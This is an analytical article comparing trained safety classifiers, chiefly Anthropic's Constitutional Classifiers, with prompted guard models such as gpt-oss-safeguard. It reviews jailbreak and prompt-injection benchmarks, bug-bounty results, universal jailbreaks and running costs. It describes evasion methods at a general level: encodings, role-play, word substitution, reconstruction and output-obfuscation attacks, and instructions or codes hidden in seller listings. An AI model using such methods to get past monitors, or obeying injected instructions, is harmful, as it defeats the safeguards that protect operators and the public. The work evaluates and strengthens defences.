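| Keeping the system prompt secret | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

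Both guard models resisted prompt injection less often than the models they came from. The failure rate rose from 22% to 27% for the larger model and from 36% to 49% for the smaller one. The larger model became better at keeping secrets, so the training did not weaken it on every test. The decline is in the tests where the user wants the model to output particular words, as a seller hoping for a 0 would. OpenAI writes that more research is needed to understand the decline.

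These scores come from chat use, not classification. OpenAI does not intend the guard models for chat and tested them there only because anyone can download them and use them that way. It also considers resistance to conflicting instructions less important for these models, since end users should not interact with them directly. But the recommended layout of a classification call puts the seller's listing in the user message, so an untrusted person's text reaches the model even if that person never interacts with it directly.

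Even so, a score of 0.512 does not mean that half of all listings with hidden instructions would get through. In a classification call, the model's task under the policy is to judge the user message, not to respond to it. This could make the model more resistant to hidden instructions than it is in chat, or less resistant if it treats a seller's claim as evidence about the product. The marketplace would need to test its own policy with listings that contain instructions.

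A fixed classifier has no policy text in its prompt that a listing could contradict. But if it is a language model, as Anthropic's input classifier is, the content it classifies can still mislead it. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), a single handwritten injection got past all five classifiers tested, including versions of Llama Guard. To catch it, each classifier would have needed a threshold so low that it would also have refused at least 30% of the harmless requests in AlpacaEval, a general set of instructions.

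*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in a broader test of 19 guard systems, ranging from commercial moderation services to a filter that relied on GPT-4o. The attacks included instructions aimed at the guard itself. Most of the systems remained vulnerable, although they held up better when the underlying content was more severe. Neither training a classifier nor prompting a general model was enough to prevent these failures.

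Training a guard model against instructions addressed to it appears to help. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard for web-browsing agents that its developers trained this way. In their own tests, it still caught nearly all malicious content when such instructions were present. General models have also become more resistant. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI included automatically generated prompt injections in the training of GPT-5.6, and the model's resistance rose as training went on.

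### Independent tests under attack

Anthropic does not offer its classifiers as a separate product, so outside researchers could not repeat its experiment. They have instead compared prompted general models with specialised filters that anyone can buy or download. Prompting has often done better in these tests than it did in Anthropic's.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, asked six general models whether prompts were harmful and compared their answers with those of five specialised products. All six ranked above the products on a combined score for disguised requests, undisguised requests and false positives. The best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, was itself a general model (GPT-3.5) with an elaborate prompt.

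The general models' lead was smaller under attack than the combined score suggests. GPT-4 caught 87% of the disguised requests. LLM Guard, a specialised filter, caught 80%, more than Mistral Large (64%) or DeepSeek V3 (61%). It ranked far below them because it caught almost none of the undisguised requests. (This reading assumes that the headings of two columns in the published results are swapped. The figures under the heading for attacks closely match the products' average results on undisguised requests.)

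*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a follow-up benchmark that shares an author with the first, separates these tasks more clearly. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers. On jailbreaks, the general models had higher median detection than the dedicated detectors on three of four datasets. On harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak, the general models had a median false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for the dedicated detectors, which often reacted to the form of the request rather than to what the user wanted.

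Prompt injection was the exception. The best two dedicated detectors caught 95.6% and 92.1% of the injections, and the second had a false-positive rate of only 0.3%. No general model caught more than 69.2%. But Waibl and colleagues asked the general models to look for harm, not injection, so a more specific prompt might have narrowed the gap. The test also measured whether classifiers could recognise injections, which is a different ability from ignoring them, and the injections were not necessarily aimed at the classifier.

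In this benchmark, newer or larger models from the same developer mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks, so a prompted model newer than those in Anthropic's test won't necessarily do better against attacks. GPT-5.4, for example, flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts, down from 15.9% for GPT-5.2, but its detection rate also fell, from 90.5% to 86.4%. Of the 19 systems tested, 17 caught less than half of the attacks that used one particular kind of disguise.

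Waibl and colleagues' result is compatible with Anthropic's because they tested a different kind of specialised system. They ran each specialised system only on its main task, so the jailbreak test included five dedicated attack detectors but not content classifiers such as Llama Guard 4. They also used a different labelling policy. Their benchmark labels a harmless request as harmless even if it uses a jailbreak technique, whereas Anthropic's input classifier is supposed to block any attempt to set up a secret code. Anthropic's classifier could therefore score poorly on some of their prompts while correctly following its own policy.

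Trained content classifiers can do badly on unfamiliar attacks too. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on prompts from public collections and on 145 new prompts. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some models were trained on the public prompts.

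The new prompts may also have included requests that the guard models' policies do not cover. More than half used a business or research setting, and corporate espionage was among the subjects. If a model's policy does not cover espionage, letting such a request through reflects a difference in policy rather than a failure under attack. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points by Young's estimate. Qwen3Guard's drop is far larger than that, but Granite Guardian's is hard to distinguish from zero.

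Young also found that two of the guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. This can happen only when a classifier is free to generate text. Software can prevent it by accepting only a permitted label, or by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels as Shieldstral does, but the model can still choose the wrong label.

*STACK* (2025) reports nearly the opposite of Anthropic's result. Gemma 2, a general model given a few examples in its prompt and no training for the task, withstood attacks better overall than ShieldGemma, which Google had fine-tuned from the same model. Size cannot explain the difference. Fine-tuning a model as a classifier evidently does not guarantee that it will resist attacks better. Anthropic trained its classifiers on many texts rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and this may matter more than whether a classifier is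 trained at all.

Developers can also train a policy-in-prompt guard model on attacks. *SingGuard* added synthetic attacks to its training data, including attacks that combine images and text. In the paper's own tests, the model had the highest average F1 score in each of six groups of benchmarks, but those averages cover much besides attacks and include no comparison with Anthropic's system. To separate the effect of attack training from that of a fixed policy, researchers would have to train both designs on the same attacks and put the full constitution in the guard model's prompt.

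## Resistance to universal jailbreaks

An attack success rate is an average, so it can hide a universal jailbreak, which is the failure that matters most on dangerous subjects. Suppose researchers try 100 attack methods on ten questions each, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate is 5% whether 50 methods each get one answer or five methods each get all ten. In the second case, the five methods are universal jailbreaks, and anyone who learns one of them effectively has a model without safeguards.

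In their automated comparison, Sharma and colleagues found no single text transformation that got the model with trained classifiers to answer all ten questions. But people who can adjust an attack after each failure are a harder test, and Anthropic has paid several groups of them to try.

### Why a process with many steps needs a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues focus on non-experts who want to carry out a long technical process, such as making a chemical weapon. These people need detailed help with most of the steps and can't tell whether an answer is correct, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use to them.

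To illustrate this, Sharma and colleagues model a process with N steps, all of which must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time if the answer is about as detailed as one from a model without safeguards, and 50% of the time if it has half the detail. The most successful red teamer in their first bug bounty got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. The model therefore assumes that an attacker facing the classifiers has a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. The average chance of completing a step is

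p = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The chance of completing the whole process is 0.95ᴺ without safeguards and 0.77ᴺ with them.

| Steps | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8-fold |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 67-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

A jailbreak for a single question raises the attacker's chance of success on one step from 0.77 to 0.95, which multiplies the chance of succeeding on every step by 1.2. A universal jailbreak makes the same improvement on each step, which multiplies that overall chance by 36,000 over 50 steps.

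Sharma and colleagues simulated 50 steps and report a larger reduction, with a median of about 100,000-fold. They describe the simulation only briefly, but the difference between a median and an average probably explains much of the gap. In a typical run, 20 of the 50 steps would get half-detailed answers. Each of these cuts the chance of success by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and 1.9²⁰ is about 376,000. Runs with fewer half-detailed answers are far more likely to succeed, and they raise the average chance of success enough that the average reduction is only 36,000-fold.

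### What happens if the steps are not independent

The 36,000-fold reduction depends on the assumption that getting a full answer at one step is independent of getting one at the next. This assumption fails for a universal jailbreak. The variations below keep the 50 steps and the same basic numbers but change how the steps are related.

| Assumption | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Reduction |
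|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |
| 1% of attackers have a universal jailbreak | 7.7% | 0.08% | 100-fold |
| Each attacker gets full answers at every step (60%) or half-detailed ones at every step (40%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 1.7-fold |
| Independent steps, with one retry after a failure | 88% | 6.6% | 13-fold |

The third row has the same average success per step as the first, 0.77, yet the safeguards hardly matter. More generally, if a share u of attackers have a universal jailbreak, the success rate with safeguards is

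u × 0.95⁵⁰ + (1 − u) × 0.77⁵⁰.

Unless u is extremely small, the first term dominates and the reduction is about 1/u. Protection then depends almost entirely on how many attackers can find, buy or copy a universal jailbreak. Improving the classifier's average performance against other attacks adds little.

The last row concerns a weakness that Sharma and colleagues acknowledge: people can often recover from a mistake by asking again. The calculation's assumptions favor attackers, because they are taken to notice each failure and to get a fresh chance with each retry. If a retry uses the same half-detailed answer, the reduction is 186-fold.

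Uneven difficulty instead increases the reduction. If an attacker succeeds 95% of the time on half the steps and 59% on the other half, the average is still 77%, but the reduction rises to about 149,000-fold because the attacker must also get past the hardest steps. Sharma and colleagues present their model as an illustration, and these variations show why the 100,000-fold figure should not be read as an estimate of real protection.

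### The first bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested their prototype with HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Over two months, these participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic says "over 3,000 hours".

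Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers were at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. Rewards went up to $15,000 per report, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions at half detail, though nine had answers to more than six. At full detail, no report had answers to more than five. Even when Sharma and colleagues combined each participant's reports, no participant had answers to more than six.

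These results also allow a rough check of the independence assumption. Over 30 of the 113 reports succeeded on the easiest question, and only four on the hardest. If every question had a success rate of 35%, a generous estimate even for the easiest, and successes were independent, about three reports would have answered more than six questions. Nine did, even though most questions were harder than that, so successes clustered in certain reports. Some of this clustering reflects the red teamers' skill, but some probably comes from strategies that carried over from one question to the next.

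The grading erred in both directions. In many high-scoring reports, participants exploited the scoring system by rewording a harmful question until it was nearly innocent or by drawing out very long answers that happened to match many of the expected points. Sharma and colleagues believe such answers would help an attacker much less than their scores suggest. But participants were paid once an answer reached half detail and had little reason to try for more, so the full-detail results may understate what they could have done.

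The main limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Resisting jailbreaks is much easier for a classifier that can refuse nearly half of all requests than for one that must let almost all harmless requests through. The bounty showed that a trained classifier could withstand thousands of hours of attack, but with a refusal rate that no marketplace or chatbot company would accept.

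### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. The demonstration drew 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and an estimated 3,700 hours of effort. All 339 had passed the first level, so the count seems to exclude people who didn't.

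No participant passed all eight levels in the first five days of the contest, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Another was borderline, because it needed parts of the answer in the prompt for the last question and substantial changes for some of the other questions. The other two participants answered every question, but their strategies did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000. The most successful techniques were encodings, role-play, replacing suspicious words with harmless ones, and prompt injection.

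The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses. The grader made some mistakes, but Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of results.

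One universal jailbreak against the demonstration system and none against the prototype is too little evidence to conclude that the demonstration system was weaker. At the demonstration's rate of one in 3,700 hours, the first bounty's 4,720 hours would have produced about 1.3 on average, with a 28% chance of producing none. The two tests also differed in their questions, prizes and feedback.

Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak. This appears to refer to the public demonstration, since the previous year's HackerOne programme had found none.

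### Judging an answer together with its question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack that got past separate input and output classifiers in further testing. A reconstruction attack splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text and has the model reassemble them. An output obfuscation attack makes the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without seeing the request.

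The marketplace could have the same problem. Suppose a seller gets the language model to call the workshop charge by the name of a harmless product. The output classifier receives an ordinary listing for that product and must give it the same score whether or not a code exists, because it computes f(a) from the answer a alone. The input classifier computes f(q) from the request q, and may miss the code if the seller has hidden it well. Lowering the output classifier's threshold would only block sellers who really offer the harmless product.

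An **exchange classifier** computes f(q, a). It first scores the request alone, then scores the answer together with the request, in small batches of tokens, as the model writes. The same listing can therefore score high after the coded request and low after an ordinary one. This also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the model's answer often reveals the attack when it starts to reassemble the pieces.

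Anthropic's researchers took an input classifier that had already learned to recognise attempts to set up codes, and gave it the model's answer as well as the prompt. This did not require a new training method.

Disguises also make the protected model less useful to the attacker, because the model has to work around them. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. Small losses add up over a long process. In the step model, if a universal jailbreak reduced the chance of success at each step from 0.95 to 0.90, the chance of completing 50 steps would fall from 7.7% to 0.5%. The researchers are still concerned, because the difference between 32.3% and 49% suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

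### How far the red-teaming results separate four systems

Anthropic paid red teamers to attack four systems, with eight questions for each. It counted a finding as a high-risk vulnerability if a single attack got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions at half detail or better. The campaigns differed in size, so the researchers compared findings per query.

The intervals in the table are not from Anthropic. They assume that findings occur independently at a constant rate, so that the number of findings follows a Poisson distribution. For one finding, the 95% interval for the expected number μ runs from the value at which one or more findings would have a probability of only 2.5%,

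1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 0.025,

to the value at which one or none would have a probability of only 2.5%,

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.57.

Dividing by 0.198 million queries gives 0.1 to 28 findings per million.

| System | Protected model | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
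| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

All four intervals overlap heavily. Anthropic says the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half, and the observed rates differ by a factor of 2.1. But with counts of 13 and 2, the older system's true rate could be from half to about 19 times the exchange classifier's. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

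The three newer systems together had eight findings in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million. This is moderately good evidence that exchange classifiers as a group are harder to break than separate ones, although the interval for the ratio of their rates still just includes 1. A campaign would need roughly 2.5 million queries on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate half that of the oldest system.

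These intervals understate the uncertainty. One participant can submit several versions of the same discovery, so findings are not fully independent. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their scoring guides and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting non-universal attacks that would have counted as high-risk findings. The effect of moving to exchange classifiers is also hard to isolate, because the model that judged answers became larger at the same time as it gained access to the request.

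Universal jailbreaks were even rarer. Against the separate classifiers, four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and participants reported that these took an average of 27 hours' work. One such attack succeeded against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the programme found one for the final system, whose only high-risk finding took 30 hours. But participants spent only 1,736 hours attacking the final system. At the rate of universal jailbreaks seen in the public demonstration, that much effort would produce none 63% of the time.

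The most solid improvement is that ordinary users are refused far less often. Each of the four systems refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, compared with the prototype's 44%. Finding four universal jailbreaks took nearly 700,000 queries even against the oldest of the four, so an operator no longer has to refuse a large share of harmless requests to make such attacks hard to find.

### Universal jailbreaks found outside the bounty programme

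*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no attack in the bounty got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. According to a footnote, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty's result therefore depends heavily on who takes part. The table above does not include the outside experts' findings, and nobody can add them to the rates without knowing how many queries or hours the experts needed.

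Anthropic's statement in its summary that no red teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak applies only to the final system, which came later, not to the whole line of exchange classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) has since reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers and got past GPT-5's input classifier.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The institute counts an attack as a jailbreak only if it extracts forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

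Resistance has nonetheless increased in some areas. For two systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. A publicly known method worked on the earlier system, but the later system required a new method. The institute does not name the systems, so the increase can't be attributed to either classifier design.

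The institute's seven hours is the time a specialist spent on one success, while the thousands of hours in Anthropic's programmes include everyone who tried and failed. The seven hours should therefore be compared with the 27 hours for the average universal jailbreak of the separate classifiers, although the questions, the tools and the testers' experience differ.

### Tests of policy-in-prompt monitors

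No matched test of the two designs is known. Such a test would compare a fixed classifier with a policy-in-prompt monitor on the same model, with equal refusal rates, the same questions and equally skilled attackers. Published evidence shows that people can find universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's monitors, but not how the monitors' resistance compares with that of Anthropic's classifiers.

The closest relevant work is the UK AI Security Institute's testing of OpenAI's biology safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which began in May 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says the testers submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. They found universal jailbreaks of the monitoring systems by hand and with automated methods, and OpenAI used these attacks to measure and improve its monitors. By the end, a universal attack on the whole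 system required sophisticated techniques, and developing it triggered many moderation flags. The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

In its announcement, OpenAI does not report how many queries or hours each universal jailbreak took, so its results cannot be compared with Anthropic's rate. It mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing in three campaigns, but not how many universal jailbreaks that testing produced. OpenAI also gave the institute's testers help that ordinary attackers lack by turning off account bans, sharing its internal policy guidance and letting them read the monitor's chain of thought. A tester can learn from a monitor's reasoning which part of the policy it has misapplied, but can learn from a fixed classifier's score only that an attack came closer to the threshold.

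Published detection rates don't measure resistance to universal jailbreaks, because the same rate can result from random misses or from one way of writing prompts that gets past the classifier. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's reasoning monitor for ChatGPT Agent caught 84% of weaponization content. If the other 16% were scattered at random, an attacker would have a less than one in two million chance (0.16⁸) of getting past the monitor on all eight questions of a test like Anthropic's. If one way of writing prompts accounted for the 16%, that method could be a universal jailbreak.

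Fixing reported vulnerabilities also makes later comparisons harder. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, points out that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities red teamers had reported, so it is unclear how hard it is to find new ones. Anthropic's bounties and public demonstration at least measured how systems held up when participants could attack their classifiers repeatedly under stated rules.

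More recent evidence has the same limitations. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 include a trained reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. GPU-hours can't be converted into human hours or findings per query. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. It does not say whether the method was universal or which layer of the safeguards failed.

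The subject of the policy can matter more than these differences between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a red teamer from the institute describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Developers have concentrated their effort on a few dangerous areas. A policy-in-prompt monitor can be given rules for a neglected subject without retraining, but nobody has shown that the added rules would withstand attack as well as rules its developers have tested for months.

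Open weights pose a further problem for gpt-oss-safeguard. The institute's testers set off many flags while developing attacks on OpenAI's hosted system, which would give the company a chance to ban a real attacker. Someone attacking the marketplace could download gpt-oss-safeguard and practise on a private copy without setting off any. They would still have to guess the marketplace's policy, unless they found a universal jailbreak that worked under many policies.

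## What each design costs to run and to build

A safety classifier adds computation to every exchange it screens, so a small cost per call can become a large bill. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, its trained classifiers cost less than the prompted ones, mainly because they ran on a smaller model. Keeping the policy out of the prompt saved very little on that traffic, but it matters much more for short texts such as the marketplace's listings.

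### Reconstructing Anthropic's 2025 estimate

To estimate running costs, Sharma and colleagues counted the tokens in 1,000 random Claude.ai exchanges. The average input had 19,323 tokens and the average output had 607. When they ran their chain-of-thought classifiers on the same exchanges, the input classifier generated an average of 233 tokens of reasoning and the output classifier generated 250.

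They then priced these tokens at Anthropic's list prices. In late 2024, the programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Claude 3.5 Haiku at $1 and $5. Anthropic announced in *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* that it was cutting the Haiku price to $0.80 and $4. Willison (2024) noted the cut in *5th December 2024*, the month before Sharma and colleagues published their work.

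At these prices, the protected Sonnet model costs

(19,323 × $3 + 607 × $15) / 1,000,000 = $0.0671

per exchange. The trained input classifier reads the input, and the trained output classifier reads the output. Both are Haiku models, so together they cost

(19,323 + 607) × $0.80 / 1,000,000 = $0.0159.

The input classifier also produces one output token, which costs almost nothing. The output classifier produces none, because its value head returns a number. The overhead is therefore about 24% of the protected model's cost, close to the published 23.7%. The older Haiku price would have given about 30%, so the published figure must be based on the lower price.

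Sharma and colleagues show the overhead of the prompted systems only in a chart, but the same arithmetic gives it.

| System | Classifier model | Classifier cost per exchange | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.0159 | 24% |
| Prompted, zero-shot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.0598 | 89% |
| Prompted, chain of thought | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.0670 | 100% |

### Most of the saving comes from the smaller model

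The trained and zero-shot systems process almost the same number of tokens, so the gap between 24% and 89% comes entirely from the price of the model. A zero-shot classifier built on Haiku would also have cost 24%, and a trained classifier built on Sonnet would also have cost 89%. The prototype in the first bug bounty was a trained classifier built on Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues later switched to Haiku to reduce overhead.

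Reasoning accounts for another 11 percentage points on Sonnet. On Haiku it would have added only about 3, because 483 reasoning tokens are few compared with an input of more than 19,000.

Training still contributed to the saving by making the smaller model good enough. The trained Haiku classifiers stopped more attacks than the prompted Sonnet ones. Sharma and colleagues did not test a prompted Haiku, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection an operator would lose by using the small model without training it.

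The policy text adds almost nothing to the estimate, because Sharma and colleagues assume that the instructions around each text are cached (processed once, then reused) and count the reuse as free. A classifier with 32 examples in its prompt therefore has the same estimated input cost as one with none.

Anthropic's 2025 list price for cached text was a tenth of the normal input price. If two Sonnet classifiers each read a 2,000-token policy from the cache, the overhead would rise by about 2 percentage points. With 32 examples of 500 tokens each, it would rise by about 14 points. Treating cached text as free therefore understates the overhead most for the version with examples.

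List prices are also only a rough measure of computation, because they include a profit margin that may differ between models. They have changed a lot since 2025, when Haiku's input price was about a quarter of Sonnet's. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic charges the same $0.10 for cached text on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is a twentieth of Sonnet's normal input price. This implies that Sonnet's normal price is $2 and that Haiku's is now a twentieth of it. If Haiku 5.5 classifiers protected Sonnet 5.5, the overhead on an exchange of the same average length would be about 5% at most.

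This makes using a small model more valuable, but an operator may no longer have to train one. A current small model saves just as much if it can follow the policy well enough from a prompt.

### Short texts reverse the result

The marketplace's listings are much shorter than the average Claude.ai conversation. Suppose a draft listing has 150 tokens, the policy has 500, and a reasoning classifier writes 250 before its label. These counts are invented, but the policy length is within the range that worked best in OpenAI's early tests, and the reasoning is about as long as that of Anthropic's classifier. The table gives the cost of a million drafts at early 2025 prices, with the cached policy billed at a tenth of the input price.

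| Classifier | Draft | Policy | Reasoning | Label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Haiku | $120 | None | None | $4 | $124 |
| Haiku with the policy | $120 | $40 | None | $4 | $164 |
| Haiku with the policy and reasoning | $120 | $40 | $1,000 | $4 | $1,164 |
| Sonnet with the policy | $450 | $150 | None | $15 | $615 |
| Sonnet with the policy and reasoning | $450 | $150 | $3,750 | $15 | $4,365 |

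Sonnet with reasoning costs 35 times as much as the trained Haiku classifier, compared with about four times on Anthropic's traffic. Model size no longer explains most of the difference. Even when both classifiers use Haiku, the one that reads the policy and reasons costs more than nine times as much, because it writes more tokens than the draft contains and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

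Without caching, processing the policy would cost $400 per million drafts on Haiku, more than three times as much as processing the drafts themselves. An operator that screens short texts should therefore check that its provider caches prompts as short as the policy.

If Sonnet writes the marketplace's listings, turning 100 tokens of seller's notes into a 150-token draft, the writing costs $2,550 per million drafts. Checking the drafts with the trained classifier would add 5% to that cost, while checking them with Sonnet, given the policy and allowed to reason, would add 171%.

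### Escalating instead of refusing

Later versions of Anthropic's system became cheap by running the expensive classifier on only a small part of the traffic. They use a **cascade**, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second stage costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

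C = c₁ + e × c₂.

The first-stage model in *Constitutional Classifiers++* was about a third as large and costly as the second-stage model, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second model's cost, c₂, is 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running the larger model on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total.

A classifier that refused 10% of requests would be useless, but a false alarm in the first stage only sends the exchange to the second stage for another check. Anthropic's researchers could therefore set a low threshold for the first stage, which flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. A small model is good enough for this stage because it doesn't have to separate real attacks from near misses. It does have to catch nearly all the attacks, since the second stage checks only the exchanges that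 the first stage flags.

The researchers compare the compute of four systems, with the older pair of separate classifiers set at 100.

| System | Relative compute | Traffic that reaches the large classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | All |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | All |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | About 10% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 3.5 | About 5.5% |

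The exchange classifier costs more because a Haiku-sized model now also checks the answers, which a smaller model used to do. The 50% increase is still surprising, because answers made up only 3% of the tokens in the 2025 estimate. The traffic may have changed, or the cost of rereading a long cached request with each new batch of answer tokens may add up.

The exchange classifier costs 5.4 times as much to run as the cascade. By the arithmetic above, escalation accounts for a factor of 2.3, and the rest comes from newer models and a more efficient software pipeline. The researchers attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone. Combined with the saving from escalation, that would make the total reduction nearly sevenfold, so at least one of these figures must be approximate.

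The saving also depends on what people use the system for. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, a cascade is cheaper than running the second stage on everything only while it escalates less than two thirds of the traffic. A shop that sold only fireworks might well exceed that share, because a small classifier trained to detect explosives would flag almost every listing.

### Probes that read the protected model's activations

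The final system replaces the small first-stage model with a probe. The activations it reads are the numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token on the way to predicting the next one. Normally the system discards them after use. A probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results:

zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b, pₜ = σ(zₜ).

Here ψₜ is the list of activations for token t from all layers, W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the raw score zₜ into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

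Running a probe takes very little computation, because it uses activations the protected model has already computed. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Averaging the raw scores over 16 tokens in training keeps a single word from triggering a false alarm. Suppose the word "charge" in a harmless listing for a phone charger gets a raw score of 4, and the 15 tokens before it each get −2. The score of 4 alone corresponds to a probability of 98%, but the average of −1.6 corresponds to 16%. When the system is in use, an exponential moving average replaces this average. It gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens. In training, the averaged scores also set each token's weight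 in the loss, so the probe doesn't have to flag a harmless opening.

A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in the training data. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes on fewer layers did worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers. That would be a serious fault if the system refused those requests outright, but it matters less in a first stage.

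The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the large classifier's than the two external classifiers' mistakes overlapped with each other. The researchers therefore keep the probe's score when they escalate an exchange, and combine the two:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

On the recorded attacks, a cascade of this kind let fewer through than the Haiku classifier alone, while using about a hundredth of the compute. This result somewhat overstates the cascade's robustness, because the recorded attacks could not adapt to the probe. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, so the system uses about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on every exchange. Anthropic estimates a total overhead of roughly 1% if the system is applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. That fits the earlier estimate, since 3.5% of a 24% overhead is 0.8%.

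Only whoever runs the protected model can put a probe on it, because a probe reads the model's activations. If the marketplace buys access to a language model over the internet, it receives only text. It could run a second, open-weight model on the same text and probe that, but this requires a full pass through the second model, which is the extra computation a probe is meant to avoid. A marketplace that hosts its own open-weight model already has the activations.

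A probe is tied to one model as well as one policy. Its weights are fitted to activations in particular layers of that model, so a company that replaces the model has to train a new probe even if the policy is unchanged. An external classifier can stay in place because it reads only text.

### Paying for reasoning on every call

OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can be "time and compute-intensive" and difficult to scale across all of a platform's content. It recommends the model when a label's quality and explanation matter more than speed. Traditional classifiers can perform very well with little delay and low running costs.

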